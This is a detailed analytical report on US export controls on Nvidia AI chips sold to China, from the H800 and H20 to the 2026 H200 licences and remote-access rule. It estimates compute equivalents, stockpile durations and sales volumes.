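| NVLink bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |

The H200 is a later version of the H100 with the same die. According to IFP, it has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, of a more advanced type than the H100's five. It matches the H100 in arithmetic performance and has better memory than both the H100 and the H20.

### Weak in training, strong in inference

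In pre-training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at a time. Each parameter it reads from memory takes part in a great many operations, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. The number of H20s that match one H100 is then:

989 / 148 ≈ 6.7

This figure assumes that both chips reach equal utilisation. The H20 may reach somewhat higher utilisation, because its memory and interconnect are very fast relative to its processor, so it should spend less time waiting for data. If the H20 reached 60% utilisation and the H100 40%, 4.5 H20s would match one H100. With equal utilisation, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s, plus the servers, network and electricity for them, to train V3 as quickly as it did on 2,048 H800s.

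To generate one token of an answer for one user, by contrast, a chip has to read every active parameter from memory, and it does only about two operations with each. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so that is about one operation per byte. In the time it takes to read a byte, the H100 can do about 295 operations and the H20 about 37, so both chips spend most of their time waiting for memory. The H20's memory is 19% faster than the H100's, which is close to the advantage of over 20% in language-model inference that Patel and colleagues reported.

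The H20's advantage depends on how the operator runs the chip. A server normally answers many users at once, using each parameter it reads for all of them. By the same simple calculation, arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. The H100 is also much faster at reading a long question. But the calculation leaves out the memory that the chip must read for each user's conversation, and including it would favour the H20. The "20% faster" claim is fair for some inference work, but not all.

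IFP argues that the H20 also matters for frontier development because developers use inference to generate synthetic training data and carry out reinforcement learning. The ratio of 6.7 therefore applies to pre-training, and the H20 does better in the stages that mostly involve generating text.

### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

The best-known evidence that a Chinese company trained a large model on H20s concerns Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that Tencent released in November 2024. Gupta and colleagues, three researchers at Berkeley, examined the code Tencent published with the model to try to work out which chips Tencent had used.

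The researchers narrowed down the chips by elimination. The training script uses a communication library that only works with Nvidia chips. It also specifies bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia has supported only since the A100's generation, and lets chips in different servers read each other's memory directly, a feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. That leaves modern Nvidia data-centre chips, including the A100, H100 and H20, and the researchers say the code can't narrow it down further.

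Tencent says on the project's description page that it used H20s. Some indirect evidence supports this. Tencent had tuned the network settings in ways that cloud customers rarely can, and none of the cloud services the researchers checked rented out H20s, so the chips were probably Tencent's own. But IFP, which also thinks Tencent trained on H20s, points out that the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the compute of pre-training, so Tencent may have pre-trained the model on other chips.

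The claim is plausible, though. IFP cites a training compute of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H20s would take 68 days to do that much computation, and Tencent could afford that many.

Gupta and colleagues go further and conclude, less convincingly, that better software can overcome a control based on hardware thresholds. They put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, a figure they take from Mujtaba's article, but the H20's peak speed for training is 15% of the H100's. The techniques they list, such as mixtures of experts, 16-bit arithmetic and splitting a model across many chips, are also standard among US developers. These techniques help a US developer with H100s as much as a Chinese developer with H20s, so they don't close the gap between the two.

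Hunyuan-Large is decent evidence that H20s can train a good model, but not that they can support a training run at the US frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, over 140 times as much as Hunyuan-Large. Finishing a run of that size in 100 days at 40% utilisation would take about 146,000 H100s or 980,000 H20s.

### Time on the market and numbers sold

Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 in March 2023. According to IFP, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months, until 23 October 2023, when the US government told Nvidia to stop exporting it immediately. That was more than three weeks before the new rule was due to take effect.

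There are no good public figures for how many H800s Nvidia sold. Nvidia earned more than $9 billion in China over about a year, but that includes all its products, even gaming cards. If all of that money had come from H800s at an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia would have sold roughly 300,000 of them, so the true number must be well below that. Nvidia sold more of the H20s that followed, but each H800 could do as much pre-training work as almost seven H20s.

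The H20 followed the H800 after a gap of a few months. Fierce Electronics' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules* reported that mass production would begin in December 2023. According to Mujtaba, Nvidia began taking orders in February 2024, at about $12,000 per chip. Nvidia could then sell the H20 without a licence for about 14 months, until the US government required one in April 2025. Sales grew by 50% every quarter for a time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well*.

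IFP estimates that Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024. In arithmetic speed, a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s. In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered another $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. That order equals about 200,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, about the same as xAI's Colossus cluster, which has 200,000 chips and, according to an IFP footnote, uses H100s. IFP described the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, which is true of the number of chips but not of their combined speed. Both H100 equivalents understate the H20s' value for inference.

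Since 2022, sellers have needed a licence even for chips below the thresholds if they know the chips will go into a supercomputer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second, or 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s would reach this limit and easily fit in that space. It infers that Tencent had probably already broken the rule, since training Hunyuan-Large on fewer chips would have taken four to nine months.

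This argument depends on Tencent having pre-trained the model on H20s, and on how 32-bit operations are counted. IFP uses the H20's speed in a shortened format that Nvidia calls TF32. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which IFP also lists, the limit would be about 4,500 chips. Either way, the three companies would have had to split their order into hundreds of clusters to stay within the rule.

### Drafting errors or deliberate compromises

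Critics of the controls usually call both chips loopholes. Patel and colleagues wrote that they had thought the 2023 rule closed every conceivable loophole until they saw the H20. Gupta and colleagues blame the use of thresholds, since chipmakers have strong financial reasons to build chips just below any limit. Another reading is that BIS meant to let weaker chips through so that US companies could keep some of their Chinese business.

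Allowing the H800 seems better described as an error than a deliberate choice. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that it had learned, after the first rule, that chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It probably would not have written this if it had knowingly allowed the H800. In the same document, the bureau endorsed the policy of Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, who had said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough. Selling China a chip with three times the arithmetic speed of the A100 is hard to reconcile with that policy.

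BIS seems to have expected companies to adapt their chips, including by slowing the interconnect. The 2022 rule covers any chip that has, or could be programmed to have, an interconnect of 600 GB/s, so Nvidia could not have complied by limiting the H100's interconnect in software. BIS's mistake was probably to overestimate how much a slower interconnect would hurt training.

The H20 looks more like a compromise, at least at first. In its replies to industry, BIS wrote that it wanted focused controls that would not impair civil trade, and the 2023 rule includes a lower level at which sellers only have to give notice. The limits also seem to be based on the A100, which has a TPP of 4,992, against a limit of 4,800, and a density of about 6.0, against a limit of 5.92. The H20's TPP is less than half the A100's. By BIS's measures, which are reasonable ones for training, the H20 was a weak chip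 that the rule permitted by design.

BIS left memory bandwidth out of its thresholds. According to IFP, BIS wrote them when inference played little part in developing frontier models, before reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 changed that. This may explain the October 2023 rule, but not why BIS continued to omit memory bandwidth for the next 17 months. Patel and colleagues published the H20's inference advantage eight days before the rule took effect. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, yet Nvidia could still ship 96 GB of it to China in every H20. IFP proposed either controlling chips that carry such memory or adding memory bandwidth to the thresholds. By then BIS knew what the H20 could do and already had a rule on the memory that made it useful, so the omission was no longer a drafting oversight.

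## Stockpiling and delivery before each deadline

Chinese companies had good reason to expect that the United States would ban the H800 and later the H20, so they stockpiled both chips while sales were still legal. A large enough stock can delay a ban's effect on training by a year or more. But in each round, Nvidia had to stop shipping within days of learning about the rule, so the size of the stock depended mostly on deliveries in the months before the announcement.

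### From order to working chip

Buyers start stockpiling when they expect an export rule, often because of press reports. They order more than they immediately need, and deliveries take months because Nvidia's production is limited. The government can allow a grace period between announcing the rule and putting it into effect. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* (2023) says US companies usually get a few weeks to ship goods that customers have already ordered. After that, the seller needs a licence for anything still undelivered.

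The number of chips ordered can be very different from the number delivered or installed. Most figures in press reports are for orders, including orders that Nvidia never filled. Nvidia's accounts record deliveries as revenue. Only installed chips can train a model, and they are the hardest to count because a delivered chip may sit in a warehouse until a building, electricity or network equipment is ready.

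The government gave Nvidia very little time in any of the three rounds:

| Chips | Nvidia learned of the rule | Unlicensed sales to China had to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 and H100 | 26 August 2022 | The same day |
| A800 and H800 | 17 October 2023 | 23 October 2023, instead of 17 November |
| H20 | 9 April 2025 | The same day |

Buyers of high-bandwidth memory had much longer to stockpile. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), reports of a planned ban appeared in July 2024, but the restrictions did not come until December. IFP says Huawei had stockpiled a year's worth of the memory by then.

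### The A100s already in China

The A100's deadline came eight weeks before the October 2022 chip controls took effect. Nvidia disclosed the new licence requirement in a securities filing, quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). A day later the company announced exceptions that let it continue developing the H100 in China and, for a year, handle orders through Hong Kong. But Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) points out that Nvidia still could not sell the A100 or H100 to Chinese customers without a licence.

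Nvidia estimated that the requirement might affect $400 million of sales to China that quarter (Converge Digest, 2022). That would buy at most 40,000 A100s at about $10,000 each, the price Chinese companies paid for A800s a year later. Chinese companies could not stockpile the H100 because Nvidia was still developing it.

Chinese companies kept the A100s they had already bought. The best-known stock belonged to High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company. According to RAND, DeepSeek runs a cluster of 10,000 installed A100s that it acquired before the controls, the first cluster of that size in Asia.

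At 16-bit precision, 10,000 A100s are about as fast as 3,150 H800s, more than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3. At the same utilisation, the older cluster could have trained V3 in about 37 days. In practice, it would have taken longer, because the A100 lacks the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Even so, the first round left at least one Chinese developer with enough computing power for the training run that made it famous two years later. RAND suggests that the A100s also helped DeepSeek make V3 so efficient, presumably because it could run experiments on them.

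### Orders for 2024 that came too late

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and the search company Baidu had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. They ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, due that year, and another $4 billion worth of chips due in 2024 (Malay Mail, 2023). According to Data Center Dynamics (2023), the companies ordered because they feared the Biden administration would ban the A800 as well. Nvidia gave a more ordinary explanation, telling Qian (2023) that large internet companies spend billions on data centres every year and often order many months ahead.

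Both explanations are probably true. ChatGPT had set off a worldwide rush for AI chips, so the four companies would have ordered many even without the threat of a ban. A company worried about a ban would also have wanted its chips as early as possible, but 80% of the order by value was due the following year, probably because Nvidia could not deliver faster.

The $4 billion in orders due in 2024 would have covered about 400,000 A800s, equal in 16-bit speed to 126,000 H100s. If the companies had ordered only H800s, at an assumed $30,000 each, they would have received about 133,000. Either set of chips would have had more than 60 times the 16-bit speed of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

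By November, Chinese orders had grown to more than $5 billion for 2024 alone, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023). Nvidia had already filled its 2023 orders and was trying to ship some of the 2024 orders before 17 November. *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023) describes the government notice that ended this attempt after six days. Nvidia can't have shipped much of a $5 billion order in that time, so most of it probably never arrived.

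Nvidia (2023) told investors on the day of the announcement that it expected the new controls to have no meaningful effect on its near-term results, because worldwide demand was so strong. It repeated this a week later, after the government had brought forward the date they took effect, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. IFP later made the same argument about the H20, pointing out that Nvidia's sales were limited by manufacturing capacity rather than demand. An undelivered Chinese order could therefore both reduce Chinese compute and increase US compute, if the same factory capacity went to chips for US developers.

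The number of chips Nvidia had delivered by then is less certain. CSIS counts 790,000 A800s and H800s, based on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis. That seems high, because even if all of them had been A800s, at $10,000 each, they would have cost $7.9 billion, and H800s cost far more. Nvidia disclosed only about $9 billion of sales to China for a period of about a year, and that total included its other products. The count could still be right if many of the chips reached China through server makers in other countries, whose purchases Nvidia would not have recorded as sales to China.

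Deliveries fell sharply after the October rule. Fortune (2024) reported in February that China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had dropped from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage.

### What the companies held in November 2023

Three of the four big buyers reported results within a month of the ban, and investors wanted to know how long the companies' chip stockpiles would last.

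Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was the most confident. Bloomberg (2023) reported him saying that Tencent had been the first to order H800s and had enough of them to develop its Hunyuan model for at least another couple of generations. On the *BIDU Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the company's chip reserve would let it keep improving its chatbot for "the next year or 2 years", but conceded that difficulty getting the best chips would eventually slow AI development in China.

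Alibaba gave no such assurance. It cancelled the spin-off of its cloud business and blamed the new rules (Lim, 2023, *A series of bad news stories—including an abandoned cloud spin-off plan*). It also warned that its cloud division might struggle even to fulfil existing contracts. A cloud company needs chips for its customers as well as for its own models, so its stock runs down faster. Lau also admitted that the ban would limit Tencent's ability to rent out chips. According to Morningstar, Tencent's management said again after later results that it had enough chips for its own use and was not prioritising rentals. The stockpiles thus protected the large companies' own models better than the start-ups that rented from them.

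Some smaller companies also stockpiled chips. Bloomberg reported that the start-up 01.AI had enough for 18 months and that Kuaishou, which runs a video app, had 10,000 A800s. At 35% utilisation, Kuaishou's 2023 stock could do the pre-training computation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model from 2026, in about 103 days. A run the size of Grok 4, one of the largest in the US, would take more than 14 years on the same chips.

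None of the large companies disclosed how many chips they had bought, and all had a reason to reassure shareholders. Tencent's spending gives a rough upper limit on its purchases. Tencent (2023) reported operating capital expenditure of 6.6 billion yuan (about $900 million) for the third quarter of 2023, more than five times the figure a year earlier, and attributed the increase to GPUs and servers. If Tencent had spent it all on H800s at $30,000 each, it would have bought 30,000 that quarter, and the true number must be lower.

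Lau's "generations" are also hard to convert into a number of chips. The second generation after the present Hunyuan model would need nine times its compute if each generation needed three times as much as the last, and 25 times if each needed five times as much. It would also be a little surprising if a company with plenty of spare H800s had pre-trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s a year later.

### The H20 rush of early 2025

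The next rush began in January 2025. Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, ahead of a possible ban. Fear of a ban was again only part of the reason. DeepSeek's models had become hugely popular in China, and Reuters sources cited by Fortune (2025) said in February that this was driving the orders. Smaller firms in health care and education were also buying servers to run the models.

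Supply was already tight by March. Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* described a notice in which the server maker H3C warned that H20 supplies after 20 April were uncertain and said it would favour its most profitable customers. H3C later denied issuing the notice, so it is weak evidence.

For this round, Nvidia published its own figures. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company said that the government had given it no grace period to sell its remaining H20s. Nvidia (2025) gave the amounts. The second column converts them at about $12,000 per chip, and the third uses the H20's arithmetic speed:

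| | Value | H20s | H100-equivalents for training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sold between 27 January and 9 April | $4.6 billion | 383,000 | 57,000 |
| Not shipped by 27 April because of the rule | $2.5 billion | 208,000 | 31,000 |
| Expected loss of sales, May to July | $8.0 billion | 667,000 | 99,000 |

These add up to $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion of orders that Liu reported. The match may be partly coincidence, since some of the chips sold in February were probably ordered in 2024. But it suggests that the reported orders were real and that Nvidia delivered at most 30% of them before the ban. IFP, writing just before Nvidia disclosed the ban, treated the whole order as still pending, which probably overstates how much could still be blocked.

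Nvidia also wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s and parts that it had made or ordered and could no longer sell. The write-off covers some of the same undelivered chips as the lost sales, so adding the two would count those chips twice. Unlike the chips from the orders cancelled in 2023, these did little for US developers, because the H20 had almost no market outside China. In the following quarter Nvidia sold no H20s in China, and Fortune (2025) reported in August that sales of H20 stock elsewhere had added only $180 million to revenue.

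The undelivered H20s equalled about 130,000 H100s in training speed, nearly the same as the $4 billion of orders that the 2023 rule had cut off. The loss probably mattered less for training this time. US clusters had grown, so the same amount of compute made less difference to the ratio between Chinese and US training compute, and Chinese companies wanted the H20s mainly to run models.

The ban also made an earlier forecast out of date. CSIS had projected that China would receive 1.9 million H20s and similar chips over 2024 and 2025. The roughly one million H20s from 2024 and the 383,000 sold before the ban total about 1.4 million, half a million fewer than CSIS projected.

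### How long a stockpile lasts

A developer that can't buy more chips can keep enlarging its training runs until one run needs the whole stock. If the length of the runs and utilisation stay the same, the time this takes is:

time in years = ln(stock / chips the present run needs) / ln(annual growth factor)

Suppose a company holds six times as many chips as its present run needs and wants its runs to grow as fast as those of the leaders outside China, which Epoch AI put at 4.8-fold a year:

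ln 6 / ln 4.8 ≈ 1.14 years, or about 14 months

A stock of this size in October 2023 would have lasted 14 months, until around the end of 2024. During that time, the ratio between the leaders' training compute and the company's would have stayed the same.

Doubling its stock of chips lets a company keep pace for only five more months. To keep pace for 18 months, the period 01.AI mentioned, it would need more than ten times the chips its present training run uses, and for two years it would need 23 times as many. Baidu may well not have had that many, but Li promised only that its chatbot would keep improving, which it could do while falling further behind.

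The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption, starting from six times the present need | Time the stock lasts |
| --- | --- |
| Runs grow 4.8-fold a year | 14 months |
| Runs grow 2.9-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate for China | 20 months |
| 4.8-fold growth, and 10% of the chips fail each year | 13 months |
| 4.8-fold growth, and half the chips serve users | 8 months |
| 4.8-fold growth, with both the failures and the users | 8 months |

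The failure rate is an assumption for illustration. The share for users is the one Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025.

An A100 that still works performs as many operations a second in its fifth year as in its first. The 4.8-fold growth already includes better chips, so deducting hardware progress from the stock as well would count it twice. However, the stockpiler keeps paying for the extra electricity and space that older chips need.

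Inference uses far more of the stock, and demand for it can rise quickly. Baidu's outside customers sent over 50% more queries a day in the first half of November 2023 than in the first half of October. In the United States, Microsoft processed five times as many tokens in early 2025 as a year before. Better software offsets some of this growth. Baidu told investors that it had cut the cost of answering a query by 98% since March 2023, so the same hardware could handle 50 times as many queries, though a company can't count on a gain that large every year.

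The term "reserve" is a little misleading, because a company seldom leaves most of its chips idle. A developer that uses as small a share of its compute for final training runs as OpenAI did in 2024 appears to have a large reserve by the measure used here, even when all its chips are busy with experiments.

Chinese companies could make their best chips last longer by reserving them for training and using others for inference, as Lau said Tencent would do. The H20, which Nvidia began selling a few months later, suited this plan well because each H20 used for inference could free an H800 for training. When H20 deliveries stopped in April 2025, demand for DeepSeek's models was still climbing, and companies without enough H20s had to choose between using their H800s to serve users and keeping them for training.

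## The 2025 restrictions and their changes through 2026

The 2022 and 2023 rounds each centred on one published rule that stayed in force. The third round was a series of separate steps. Between January 2025 and November 2026 Washington issued a worldwide rule and dropped it, blocked the H20 and then allowed it again, opened sales of the faster H200, and finally restricted the renting of chips abroad. From the summer of 2025 Beijing also discouraged Chinese companies from buying, so a large sale of Nvidia chips to China needed the consent of two governments. What US rules allowed and what Chinese companies received often moved in different directions:

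| Step | Legal access under US rules | Deliveries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025, dropped in May | No lasting change | No visible change |
| Licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Down | Down to zero |
| H20 allowed again, July 2025 | Up | Almost none |
| Beijing discourages purchases, from July 2025 | Unchanged | Stayed close to zero |
| H200 allowed, December 2025 and January 2026 | Up | Up, but mostly from late summer 2026 |
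| Nvidia stops shipping the H200, November 2026 | Unchanged | Stopped |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Down, for rented chips | Down in South-East Asia, by early reports |

A before-and-after comparison for this round therefore depends a lot on the date chosen. The best single date is April 2025 for chips that Chinese companies buy and install in China, and November 2026 for chips they rent abroad.

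### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before President Biden left office. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. It gave countries allocations measured in total processing performance (TPP). Small orders could go ahead under an exception that required some paperwork. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, exporters using this exception had to notify BIS before any shipment with a combined TPP of 3.2 million or more, which is about 200 H100s.

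Exports of these chips to China already needed licences, so the rule would have affected Chinese developers mainly through other countries. A limit on Malaysia's chip imports, for example, would also have limited how many chips a Chinese company could rent there. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US allies had protested against it.

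The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule caused some legal confusion. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. The rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. According to Holland & Knight (2026), exporters asked BIS whether the requirement had lapsed along with the rule. On 31 May 2026, a year after the withdrawal, BIS answered that the requirement had been in force all along (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not buy H100s without a licence, but it could still rent them from somebody else.

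### The H20 in 2025

The licence requirement of 9 April 2025 reduced legal access and deliveries on the same day. It also led Nvidia to warn of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments, which the company reduced to $4.5 billion when it found that it could reuse some of the materials. The reduced charge was about 10% of the quarter's reported revenue of $44.1 billion and lowered Nvidia's gross margin by about ten percentage points.

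In July the government reversed its position and told Nvidia it would grant licences for the H20. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. The agreement was legally awkward because US law forbids charging a fee for an export licence and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, defended the sales by saying that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy" (Fortune, 2025).

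Nvidia made hardly any licensed sales. By late August some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. It thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the political problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth, or roughly 4,000 chips at $12,000 each, compared with 383,000 chips in the ten weeks before the ban.

This was partly because Beijing no longer wanted the chips. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, including hidden ways to track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The authorities then urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September they reportedly told the largest internet companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

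Deliveries after July 2025 are a poor measure of how tight the US controls were. Between April and July, US restrictions alone were enough to stop H20 sales to China. After that, Chinese companies could have bought at least some H20s if their own government had not objected. Beijing's policy was partly a response to the controls, because it was risky to depend on a supplier that Washington could suddenly cut off. The effects of the two governments' policies are therefore hard to separate completely.

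Nvidia's revenue by country is also a poor guide to where its chips go, because it is recorded by billing address and the chips may be shipped elsewhere. Fortune reported that quarterly sales billed to China fell from $3.7 billion to $2.8 billion over the year to mid-2025. Nvidia sold no H20s there in the latter quarter, so the $2.8 billion must have come from other products. Sales billed to Singapore rose by 80% to $10.1 billion, but Nvidia disclosed that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the revenue from controlled data-centre chips billed there, so the rise is weak evidence that chips were reaching China through Singapore.

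### Licences for the H200

In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's arithmetic speed.

In the January 2026 rule that put this into effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security set several conditions besides the cap on volume, according to the text in the Federal Register:

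- Exports to China must not divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for US users.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own users, to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before export.

The condition on foundry capacity is meant to keep Chinese orders from reducing US supply. Compliance is hard to check because TSMC allocates capacity long in advance and nobody can observe what it would have made without those orders.

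The testing condition brings the chips into the United States, where the government can collect its share. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the 25% as a tariff on chips entering the United States before they go on to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States, pay the tariff, have them tested and then export them. The chips probably take this route because the government may tax imports but not exports.

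Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports of the H200 as well.

### How many H200s arrived

In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the next quarter included no data-centre computing revenue from China. It repeated this in May, when MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* connected the exclusion with the wait for the H200, and it was still assuming no such revenue in August. These forecasts mean that Nvidia saw no sales there that it could rely on, but they don't prove that no chips arrived.

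The August forecast was too low. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in total data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported. China's share had been as high as a quarter before the October 2023 rule.

Nvidia did not give the number of chips. If they were all H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, there were about 80,000. This estimate can be roughly checked against the Reuters report, whose sources said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months. Eight such companies would account for all 80,000.

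80,000 H200s train models about as fast as 80,000 H100s. The H20s that Nvidia sold in the ten weeks before the April 2025 ban brought in almost twice as much money but were only as fast as 57,000 H100s. For a single developer, 10,000 H200s are a useful addition. At 40% utilisation they could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though they would need almost four years for a run the size of Grok 4.

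Reuters reported in early November that a far larger number, about 600,000 H200s, were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Their combined arithmetic speed is about equal to that of all the compute Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export controls, so sellers need a US licence to send the chips there. If the sellers had those licences, only Beijing was keeping the chips from Chinese developers.

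The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, though. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the licensed sales for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have recorded them as sold, or they may have belonged to other companies. The volume cap would also allow 600,000 only if Nvidia shipped at least 1.2 million H200s for US use. The evidence for the chips Nvidia reported selling is stronger than the evidence for the stockpile in Hong Kong.

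On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Beijing's restrictions alone could explain the halt, but Nvidia was also under heavy political pressure at home. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before amid a scandal over alleged personal ties to China. He returned on 23 November. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Deliveries fell even though the US licensing policy for the H200, and therefore legal access to it, had not changed.

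### What the remote-access rule controls

The day before Kress spoke, BIS released a rule on renting AI chips. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026), Dille calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal may explain the timing, but the House had already passed a bill with the same aim in January. The rule had unusual authors, the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

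Until then, the controls had not covered renting. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an opinion that BIS issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. BIS had concluded that a company providing computing power over a network exports nothing, because the customer never receives the hardware.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to export chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if the person doing so knows that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The same applies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.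 In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. The controlled act is still moving the chips, although news reports often describe the rule as making remote access itself an export.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rents a large block of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. BIS will review applications case by case.

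"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several that are linked to work as a unit. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips, without anyone needing a licence, to match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. Matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take just over a year, and Grok 4 more than 50 years. The limit rules out a frontier run but allows experiments and smaller models. A company might also rent fewer chips than the limit at each of several unconnected sites. That could work for inference, but a large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites would make them count as one.

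BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop. The exemption matters for ByteDance and Alibaba, which both depend on such systems. It is also difficult for data centre operators to enforce, since chips that rank videos during the day could train a language model at night.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the government stopped defending it.

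The restrictions still leave one large gap, because a Chinese company may legally build a data centre inside the United States and use it from China, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out in *No Red Flags* (2026). A chip that stays in the country is never exported, so the new licence requirement doesn't apply to it.

### The transition and the first effects

The rule took effect on publication, with some extra time for existing business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that research firm's reporting, gives the two transition deadlines as calendar dates:

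| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Deadline for completing qualifying shipments that were already on their way on 19 November |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies must have a licence to continue |

An operator that misses the February deadline faces "future export restrictions", which presumably means losing access to new US chips. Chinese companies could therefore keep using much of the compute they already rented in early December 2026. But Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also made contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements had been legal, which gives operators a reason to act before February.

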